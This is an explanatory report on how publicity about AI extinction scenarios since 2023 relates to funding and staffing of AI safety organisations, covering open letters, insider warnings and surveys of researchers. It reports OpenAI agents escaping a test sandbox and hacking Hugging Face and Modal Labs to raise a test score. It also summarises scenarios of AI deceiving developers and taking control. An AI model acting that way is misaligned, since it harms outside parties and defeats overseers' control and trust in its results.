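# Attention to AI extinction scenarios since 2023 and its effect on support for AI safety organisations

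## What is being measured, and where safety organisations stood in 2022

An AI extinction scenario is an account of how artificial intelligence could kill all or nearly all humans. For decades a small number of researchers and philosophers discussed such scenarios, mostly among themselves. Since 2023 the discussion has been public. Well-known scientists have signed warnings, newspapers have reported the warnings, pollsters have asked about the risk, and heads of government have met to discuss it. Organisations that work to reduce the risk have grown over the same period. Testing whether the publicity caused this growth requires precise terms, because being "worried about AI" can mean several different things, and a clear picture of where the organisations stood before the publicity began.

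### Extinction scenarios, existential risk and present harms

Most extinction scenarios involve either loss of control or misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. For this to happen, the systems must be able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability, and be deployed where they have the opportunity to do so. A system that manages cloud servers, for example, has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

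In misuse scenarios, humans make the fatal decision. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, gives the example of an AI that obeys its owners, who use it to wage a war destructive enough to end humanity.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the scenarios more finely, by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, a few individuals, or the AI itself. In the story where nobody intends to kill, machines become the main producers and consumers in the economy, solar panels replace farmland because they are more profitable, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments program drone fleets to strike back automatically whenever an enemy crosses a line. Each strike crosses another line, and leaders who want to stop the exchange would look weak if they did. This scenario begins as ordinary military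 policy and ends with nobody in control, so the boundary between misuse and loss of control is blurry in practice.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argues that killing every human would be harder than people tend to assume. Even a disaster that killed a billion people would fall far short of "all or nearly all" of humanity. The effect on support is a separate question, because safety organisations can gain or miss out on funding whether or not the scenarios are true.

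Existential risk is a wider term than extinction risk. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to work on large global problems, uses it for anything that could cause human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity". A dictatorship that used AI to make itself permanently impossible to overthrow would count, even if it killed few people. Most of the organisations discussed below describe their purpose in these wider terms, while headlines and poll questions often mention only extinction.

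Present harms are those that AI already causes, or that people say it causes, such as bias, misinformation, fraud, sexual images made without consent, lost jobs and damage to children. Investigators can examine a fraud after it has happened, whereas the case that AI could cause extinction rests on theory, modelling and laboratory tests. The evidence for present harms is uneven. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats criminal misuse as well documented but lacking systematic data on its extent. It found no effect on overall employment, but some signs of falling demand for young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The two kinds of worry are easy to confuse in politics, because a law to protect teenagers from chatbots may be called "AI safety" even if fear of extinction played no part in it.

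### Which organisations count

A safety-focused organisation is a body outside the AI companies whose main purpose is to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Redwood Research, in California, researches techniques for keeping untrustworthy AI systems in check. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began in Oxford, does policy research. PauseAI organises protests for a halt to the most advanced AI development, and ControlAI is another well-known campaign group. Both date from 2023, so the campaign groups have almost no history before the warnings.

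Organisations that work mainly on present harms, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, fall outside the definition. Broad university institutes are hard to classify because often only some of their staff work on catastrophic risk.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also employ safety researchers, in some cases more than any independent group does. These researchers need to be counted separately, because growth in their numbers would be weak evidence that public alarm had increased support for safety work. Their salaries come from investors and customers, so a safety team can double because its company sold more. Companies also have a commercial reason to do some of the work, since a model that lies or misbehaves is a worse product.

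### Attention, awareness, concern, priority and support

A person can read about AI extinction scenarios and be frightened by them without voting differently or giving money as a result.

| Term | Meaning | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How much people and the media talk about a subject, whatever they say or believe about it | She read two long articles and sent one to her brother |
| Awareness | Whether people name AI as a possible cause of extinction without prompting | Asked what could end humanity, she answers "nuclear war, or AI" |
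| Concern | How worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the risk | "Very concerned" |
| Priority | How high people rank the issue against others, for example when deciding how to vote | Far below rent and health insurance |
| Support | Money, people or political backing that an organisation receives | None; her $20 a month goes to an animal shelter |

A pollster who asked Ruth only how worried she was would record her as very concerned, even though her concern doesn't benefit any safety-focused organisation. Other people combine the five differently. A columnist who ridicules the idea adds to attention. Someone who has never thought about the matter may still tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned", because the question prompted the thought. A billionaire can fund half of a field that the public has never heard of.

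Policy interest means the time, statements, institutions and bills that governments devote to a subject, whether or not a law results. Ministers can take a strong interest in extinction risk even if voters haven't asked them to.

### The field at the end of 2022

*New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working*, from January 2023, put the number of people working directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe at about 400 worldwide, measured in full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). About three quarters did technical research, and the rest worked on strategy, governance and advocacy. Perhaps a fifth of the technical researchers worked at AI companies, so the independent organisations had fewer people than the total suggests.

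The estimate of 400 people is loose, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours guessed, with even less confidence, that another 800 people worked in complementary roles. A few months earlier, its profile *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* had put the figure at about 300. The field may have grown a little between the two estimates, but the difference could just as easily come from how people were counted. Comparisons between later headcounts and the 2022 figure are therefore uncertain, because the true starting figure might have been half of 400 or more than double it.

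Money was also scarce, and it came from a few very wealthy people. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* put spending on the worst AI risks at around $50 million in 2020, compared with billions spent on making AI more capable. Raising $50 million a year from people like Ruth, at $20 a month each, would have taken about 200,000 donors. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), which draws mainly on the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for most of the second-largest, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Smaller funds relied partly on the same money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialised in small grants to individuals, got about 40% of its 2022 income from Open Philanthropy.

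For most of 2022, the third fortune was that of Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. His FTX Future Fund opened in February. *Announcing the Future Fund* said that the fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, and it listed the safe development of AI among the fund's areas of interest. By mid-June the fund had committed about $132 million, including some $20 million for AI. At that pace, its AI grants would have come to around $60 million a year, more than the whole field had spent in 2020.

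FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022) reported that the Future Fund's staff had already resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. The coverage in Fortune (2022) also showed how closely connected the people in this field were. One grant of $15 million had gone to Longview, a grantmaking organisation whose listed advisers included the fund's chief executive and the philosopher Will MacAskill, who also advised the fund. The following April, Reuters' *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023) described researchers at leading universities who had still not received the money they were promised.

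The remaining large donor, Open Philanthropy, could not immediately replace the lost funding. In November it paused most new commitments in AI risk and related areas while it worked out what the loss meant. Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* reports that, because of the stock market, its available assets fell by half and then recovered half of that decline, which left them at about three quarters of their peak. Even so, Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* reports more than $650 million in recommended grants across all causes for 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before.

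News outlets rarely covered AI extinction scenarios in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, nineteen days after FTX filed for bankruptcy, and within months a large part of the public had tried a capable AI system for the first time.

The end of 2022 is an awkward baseline because the field had just lost FTX, a major donor. Any later rise in funding starts from a low point, and part of it may only replace what was lost. Growth measured from the summer of 2022, when FTX money was still flowing, would be slower than growth measured from January 2023.

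### The claim, step by step

The belief that publicity leads to support is more than a casual assumption. Some of the people who publicise extinction scenarios act on a version of it. Critch and Tsimerman reason that large institutions need a degree of public support before they can take certain actions, and they hope that describing the scenarios in public will help to bring preventive measures about. Spelled out for safety-focused organisations, the claim has five parts:

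1. Warnings about extinction from AI grew in number and prominence after 2022.
2. The news media carried them.
3. The public heard them, believed them and cared.
4. Money, people and political backing followed.
5. That support would not have come anyway.

The sequence can break at any point. Step 3 alone contains three separate claims, and all three are true of Ruth, yet she contributes nothing to step 4. The sequence can also skip step 3. With so few donors and staff, a warning that changed the minds of five rich people and two hundred computer science graduates could transform the field even if public opinion did not change.

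Step 5 is the hardest to establish. Researchers can count warnings, articles, poll answers, grants and job applications. Nobody can count the grants that donors would have made in a world where AI advanced just as fast and no one raised the alarm. A student who tried ChatGPT in December 2022, concluded that the technology was much closer than she had thought and applied to a safety training programme would appear in every chart as a recruit of the extinction debate, though she may never have read a word of it. Several other causes could have produced the same growth:

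- Existing donors became richer. If this were the main cause, the same donors' giving to unrelated causes should have risen at about the same time.
- AI itself improved. Better systems prompt warnings and also persuade people directly that the problem is urgent, so the two would rise together even if the warnings had no effect.
- Incidents occurred, such as a chatbot's part in a death or an AI-assisted cyberattack. Support that came from these should jump after particular dates, and should favour groups that work on that kind of harm.
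- People worried about jobs, children, or data centres and their demand for electricity. Politicians who respond to those worries may back the same bills as a safety-focused organisation for quite different reasons.
- The field was growing before anyone outside it paid attention. By rough estimates the technical workforce had been expanding by 20 to 30% a year. At that rate 400 people would have become about 700 to 900 by the end of 2025 with no public alarm at all, so only growth beyond that would need a new explanation.

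Support can also produce attention. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, received a $4 million grant from Open Philanthropy in April 2023. In May it published a one-sentence statement on extinction, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that was the most widely reported of the warnings. Yearly totals would show money and attention both rising in 2023, but not that the money came first in this case.

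## Public warnings by scientists and AI company staff

Most of the big warnings since 2023 have been short texts that one organisation wrote and many other people signed. A signature shows that someone was willing to back the text where colleagues and employers could see it. It is weak evidence of how likely that person thinks extinction is, whether they agree with every sentence, or whether they expect anyone to act on it. A scientist who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the same letter as one who puts it at 60%.

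### The pause letter

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, and Fortune (2023) named the physicist Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn among its founders. Tallinn was already the main donor behind the second-largest funder of AI safety work, so the first big warning came from the small network of people funding the field.

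*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. Existing products and most AI research would continue. The letter's argument covered propaganda and the automation of fulfilling jobs as well as extinction.

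The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that its staff wrote the letter in consultation with AI experts such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The other signatories first heard of it when they were asked to sign. More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, when news of the letter broke, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Two days later, the institute counted over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. Some people maliciously added others' names before the institute tightened its checks. The institute's page lists 31,810 signatures, whereas *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) gave a figure of more than 50,000 within two months.

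Struckman and Kupiec, two MIT students, emailed 143 early signatories to ask why they had signed. They received answers from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and most did not envisage the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and another signatory had not read the whole letter. Those who replied shared a belief that companies were developing AI too fast, and they signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, saw the letter as the only way to attract so much interest from the media and regulators. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought it would give companies some cover for being cautious.

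The sample is small, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves than people who fully agreed. Even so, the number of signatures on the pause letter is a poor guide to how many scientists feared extinction in 2023. It is better evidence that many experts wanted publicity for AI's risks in general and expected it to have an effect, which is close to Critch and Tsimerman's reason for describing extinction scenarios in public.

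### Hinton's departure and the one-sentence statement

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies most modern AI, announced on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google. He had no sponsor or co-signatories, and asked only that scientists make sure they can control AI before they expand it further. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported him saying that he left so he could talk about the dangers "without considering how this impacts Google". Hinton had not signed the pause letter while he worked there. A missing signature is therefore also weak evidence of what someone believes, since employees may keep quiet about their fears.

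On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The centre explained in its *Statement on AI Risk* that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that a short text would create common knowledge of how many experts shared them. A worried professor who saw Geoffrey Hinton's name on the list would learn that her concern was respectable, and that her colleagues knew this too.

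Hundreds of people signed the statement, including Hinton, Bengio, Bill Gates, the US congressman Ted Lieu, professors from Chinese universities, and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the centre verified signatories by email or personal contact, and no leaders from Meta had signed. TIME called the statement the company heads' most unified yet on existential risk.

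None of those three chief executives had signed the pause letter. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that the May statement put more emphasis on existential risk than the pause letter did, but didn't call for restrictions. This helps to explain their choice, because a chief executive could sign the statement and still train larger models. Because the statement is a single sentence, a signature is also clearer evidence of the signatory's views. A person can sign a long letter while rejecting half of it, as Vardi did, but it would be strange to sign this sentence without thinking that extinction was at least a serious possibility.

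### A scenario, a book and a call for prohibition in 2025

One of the best-known warnings of 2025 was "AI 2027", a month-by-month story about the near future published in April by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting non-profit. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In the story, a leading American company uses AI systems to do its AI research, and each generation speeds up work on the next. In 2027 the staff find signs that their newest system is deceiving them.

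*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, an AI company keeps racing against a Chinese rival, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and rebuilds the system in a form that humans can check. Humans keep control, though a handful of them end up with enormous power. Kokotajlo and his co-authors presented the scenario as a forecast and did not collect signatures or make a formal demand.

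In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because companies train AI systems instead of designing them, nobody can choose precisely what a system ends up wanting. In their view, a system far more capable than humans, with aims even slightly different from ours, would take resources that people need to live, and humanity would not get a second attempt. They want an international treaty that stops further development everywhere, with governments monitoring large collections of AI chips and prepared to use force against anyone who builds in secret.

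The Future of Life Institute published a statement on 22 October about superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at essentially all mental tasks. The signatories asked for a prohibition on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Unlike the pause the institute proposed in 2023, the ban would have no fixed end date.

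AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 signatories at launch, including Hinton, Prince Harry, Richard Branson and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The Center for AI Safety soon reported more than 50,000, including five Nobel laureates and several religious leaders, and the Future of Life Institute now lists 134,015. No chief executive of a leading AI company signed. Most of the signatories have no technical knowledge of AI, so the total is weaker evidence of scientific opinion than the 2023 statement, but it does show that the demand appealed to people who agree on little else.

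### Warnings from inside the companies in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the agents had reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and OpenAI paused some training. He later said the industry might have to slow down to give society time to prepare.

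A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to control the pace of automated AI development. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories were not yet asking any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan, "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause, with a neutral party to verify that every company was complying. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

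*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains 1,134 entries copied from the public list on the day of publication. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta; 267 of the total withheld their names. The count had reached 1,324 when Willison (2026) quoted it a few days later. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The list is a poor sample of opinion across the industry because almost half of the first-day signatories worked at Anthropic, whose founders made safety a stated aim.

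As in 2023, people signed for different reasons. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote in a comment on the site that the world was in a "deadly race". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvise in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead.

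The list included Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model). Six weeks later, on 8 September, he resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, he suggested that avoiding a global race might eventually require extraordinary measures, such as a temporary ban on improving what models can do. A reporter at Fortune (2026) complained that posts like his leave the public anxious and "unsure what to do next".

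Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, saying that safety had taken second place to products, and Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic with a warning in February 2026. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) argues that Coxon's warning differed because senior people who still worked at the companies publicly agreed with it. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a post that more senior employees were generally more concerned (quoted in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026).

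The replies are stronger evidence than the resignation. Coxon had spent only four months at Anthropic and did not work on safety. He told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure to race would do later. He was reporting what his colleagues believed, and several of them confirmed it. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, found the confirmation more shocking than the accusation. His *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* describes it as close to a threat, because the people who made it were still building the technology.

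The company heads followed within days. On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that companies must make their models more capable at a slower rate, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months (Berkowitz 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Altman, Musk and Hassabis all agreed that the pace needed to slow. The whole sequence took nine hours (Berkowitz 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

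Amodei said the next day that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, but his proposal was milder. He wanted independent auditors and international rules, and wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| Date | Warning | What it asked for | Leaders of AI companies who backed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Pause letter | A halt of at least six months, immediately | Musk, and Emad Mostaque of Stability AI |
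| May 2023 | One-sentence statement | Recognition of extinction risk as a global priority | Altman, Hassabis, Amodei |
| October 2025 | Superintelligence statement | A ban until two conditions hold | No chief executive of a leading company |
| July 2026 | "Pacing the Frontier" | Tools that would make a slowdown possible | Amodei and several chief scientists |
| September 2026 | Amodei's essay | Slower progress, with outside auditors | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis |

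The toughest demands have consistently come from people outside the companies, and the pause letter of March 2023 was tougher than anything the chief executives asked for in 2026. But insiders have begun to ask for more. In 2023 the heads of the leading companies named extinction as a risk but did not ask for restrictions. By September 2026 they were asking for a slowdown, and their own employees had asked the government to prepare for one.

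Each company's condition for slowing down is that its rivals do so at the same time, so an executive who endorses a coordinated slowdown has committed to very little if the coordination never happens.

The dates also make it harder to isolate the effect of the 2026 warnings. "Pacing the Frontier" came one week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Nolan wrote that the breach appeared to have alarmed people inside and outside the companies. According to *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026), much of the response to Coxon was due to the breach, similar incidents and people's own experience of using AI agents. If safety-focused organisations gained donors or recruits in the autumn of 2026, some may have been reacting to the breach and would have come forward even if Coxon had left quietly.

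### Scientists who disagreed

Yann LeCun is the most prominent scientist to reject the warnings. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist when they signed the 2023 statement. He has argued that language models are less intelligent than a cat because they lack a grasp of the physical world and cannot really plan. He also thinks that the wish to dominate evolved in social animals and does not automatically come with intelligence. He argued that engineers would build more capable systems gradually and make them safe along the way, as they did with jet engines.

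In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents found a previously unknown software flaw, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test. It is hard to call that an inability to plan. The breach also showed that a system can do damage with no wish to dominate anyone, because breaking into another company was useful for getting a better score. Bengio and others had predicted roughly this. However, Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own tests. That fits LeCun's view that people will find faults and fix them, at least for systems at the level of 2026.

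Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called the pause letter misleading within a week of its publication. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that intelligence alone does not give a system power over the world, because power depends on what people let the system do. They also argue that companies and governments adopt new technology over decades, which leaves time to add audits, monitoring and limits on access. Their argument is strongest for uses such as medicine, where regulators already control what a machine may do. It is weaker inside AI companies, where staff hand work to the newest models as soon as they can.

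Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's main deep-learning research team, said in 2023 that he could not see how AI would lead to human extinction. He found the arguments vague and said they often amounted to claiming that it could happen because nobody can prove it couldn't. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other researchers who study AI's present harms objected that the pause letter focused on imagined future systems and distracted from what AI companies were already doing.

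### Do the warnings serve the companies?

Ng also accused large technology companies of spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Large companies can afford audits and licences more easily than small ones, so a leading company might welcome rules that hurt its rivals more. Other critics think the warnings are advertising, because a product powerful enough to end the world may attract investors.

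Two weeks after the slowdown calls, Garance Burke of the Associated Press examined what the companies stood to gain. Her report, published by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), mentions the US midterm elections and the money the companies and their investors could make by listing shares on a nervous stock market. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. Coxon had wanted a pause, but the companies used his post to present themselves as cautious market leaders.

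Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said in the same report that the companies are more comfortable discussing existential risk than the military use of AI, which already kills people. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. An OpenAI spokesperson cited the company's recent pause in training its most advanced models.

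Some of the executives' proposals do serve their own interests. Kahn notes that Amodei wanted an exemption from antitrust law for some kinds of coordination between labs, and that he named the non-profit METR as his preferred evaluator. Other facts don't fit the theory well. Altman told Fortune's editor that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026, partly because of concerns about the safety of its latest models, although he hinted that the business was not ready either. He also said he would have no problem telling investors that safety measures had cost them money.

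Events since 2023 are stronger evidence against the theory that AI companies warn of extinction to advertise their products. Outsiders were the first to call for a halt, in an open letter in March 2023, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign it. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of the smaller company Stability AI, did sign, as did Elon Musk, who had founded a new AI company that month. Musk may well have signed out of self-interest, since a pause on training anything more powerful than GPT-4 would have held OpenAI back while he caught up, but his aim would then have been to slow a competitor rather than to promote a product.

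Self-interest could explain both why some AI company leaders signed the 2023 statement and why Meta's leaders did not, so it is not much help in judging who was sincere. Meta's leaders had as much to gain from hype as anyone, but Meta was giving its models away at the time, and strict rules could have stopped it from doing so.

Defenders of the warnings reply that academics and departing employees gain nothing by issuing them. Hinton left Google so that he could speak freely. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares would have vested and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, but accusing a company of gambling with people's lives is unlikely to raise its share price.

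Some of the people and organisations that publish warnings also have something to gain from them. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety depend on donations, and Yudkowsky and Soares had a book to sell. Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic. If publicity brings safety-focused organisations money and staff, those that publish warnings have a financial interest in doing so. Their interest differs from the AI companies', because several of these organisations want governments to stop the companies' most profitable work.

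Self-interest is therefore most plausible as a partial explanation of the executives' calls in September 2026, and least plausible for Hinton and Coxon. It also does not settle whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning. Distrust of the executives did not necessarily stop people from acting on what they said. Evan Greer directs Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare. In the group's *Statement* (2026), she said that nobody could really trust anything "these self-interested billionaires say", but she also urged Congress to take the danger seriously and pass strict regulation that would not entrench the largest companies.

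## What surveys of AI researchers found

An open letter doesn't show what share of a profession supports it, because nobody counts the people who read it and didn't sign. Fifty thousand signatures could come from most of the profession or from a small, determined part of it. A survey puts the same questions privately to everyone on a list of researchers. They can answer with numerical estimates, and those who would never sign a public letter can take part too.

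### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California. In the summer of 2022 it wrote to a random half of the researchers who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 (17%) replied. In October 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from five conferences and a journal, about 20,000 people, and offered them $50 each to take part; 2,778 (15%) did. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) presented the 2023 results in January 2024. A peer-reviewed paper with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) covered both surveys in October 2025.

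ChatGPT, the pause letter and the one-sentence statement all appeared between the two surveys, so comparing the survey results is a fairly good way to test whether researchers' views changed as AI extinction scenarios became widely known.

AI Impacts asked about extinction in four ways. Every respondent received a general question, which told them to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". AI Impacts also gave each respondent, at random, one of three direct questions about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". These were the answers in 2023:

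| What respondents estimated | Number of answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by "future AI advances" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, caused by "human inability to control" advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI advances "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

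The 16.2% mean appears in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 14.4% in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), and the 19.4% in PauseAI's list of surveys. The other figures are from Grace and her colleagues.

The answers are inconsistent. Extinction through loss of control of AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so the control question covers only part of what the broader question covers. Yet the control question's median was twice as high in both 2022 and 2023, perhaps because naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. Adding a 100-year limit lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, although it excluded every later date. The general question should have produced high numbers, since it told respondents to assume that very powerful machines exist, but its mean was the lowest of the four. Respondents may have given lower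 numbers because they also had to assign probabilities to four other outcomes.

A 5% median and a 14% mean can describe the same set of answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 10, 15, 30 and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 14%. Four of the ten gave at least 10%, which is close to what AI Impacts found. If the highest answer were 20% instead of 70%, the mean would fall to 9% and the median would still be 5%. The mean depends heavily on a very worried minority, so the median is a better guide to what a typical researcher thinks.

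Each of these figures covers other outcomes as well as extinction. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, concedes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that nobody knows how much of the probability is for everyone dying and how much is for permanent disempowerment or something else. Some respondents wrote in outcomes other than extinction, and she sees some evidence that the share for literal extinction is low. Headlines that report the 5% as a "5% risk of extinction" probably overstate what the typical researcher meant.

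### Did opinion move in 2023?

The median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. A different team asked a similar question in 2019 and got 2%. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of researchers who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. Researchers who had published at the two original conferences answered much like everyone else in 2023, so the larger pool that year doesn't explain the drop.

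Between 2022 and 2023, researchers came to expect powerful AI much sooner. Their combined forecast in 2022 gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2060. In the 2023 forecast, that date was 2047. Researchers also came to think powerful AI was, if anything, slightly less likely to end in disaster.

The share of AI researchers who believed society should give AI safety research more priority rose mostly before the publicity around ChatGPT and two famous statements. Grace and colleagues found that 49% of respondents held this belief in 2016, 68% in the summer of 2022 and 70% in 2023.

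### Surveys and panels in 2025 and 2026

It is harder to tell whether estimates have risen since 2023. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, and Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon. A paper from November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, still used the 2023 answers as its human benchmark.

The best recent source is a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. Since June 2025 the institute has regularly questioned the same few hundred AI experts, as well as members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, questioning the same people repeatedly helps to separate changes of mind from changes in who replied.

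In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100. The median answer, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, which used the same definition, the median AI expert said 12% without any assumption about speed. The tournament's experts were a small and different group, so the lower figures don't prove that concern fell. But if experts had become much more concerned, at least the 2026 estimate for rapid progress should have been above 12%.

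The same panel members have answered one relevant question more than once, rating how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-level scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the experts' average rose slightly in nine months, from 7.86 to 8.06. The scale measures the size of AI's effects, whether good or bad.

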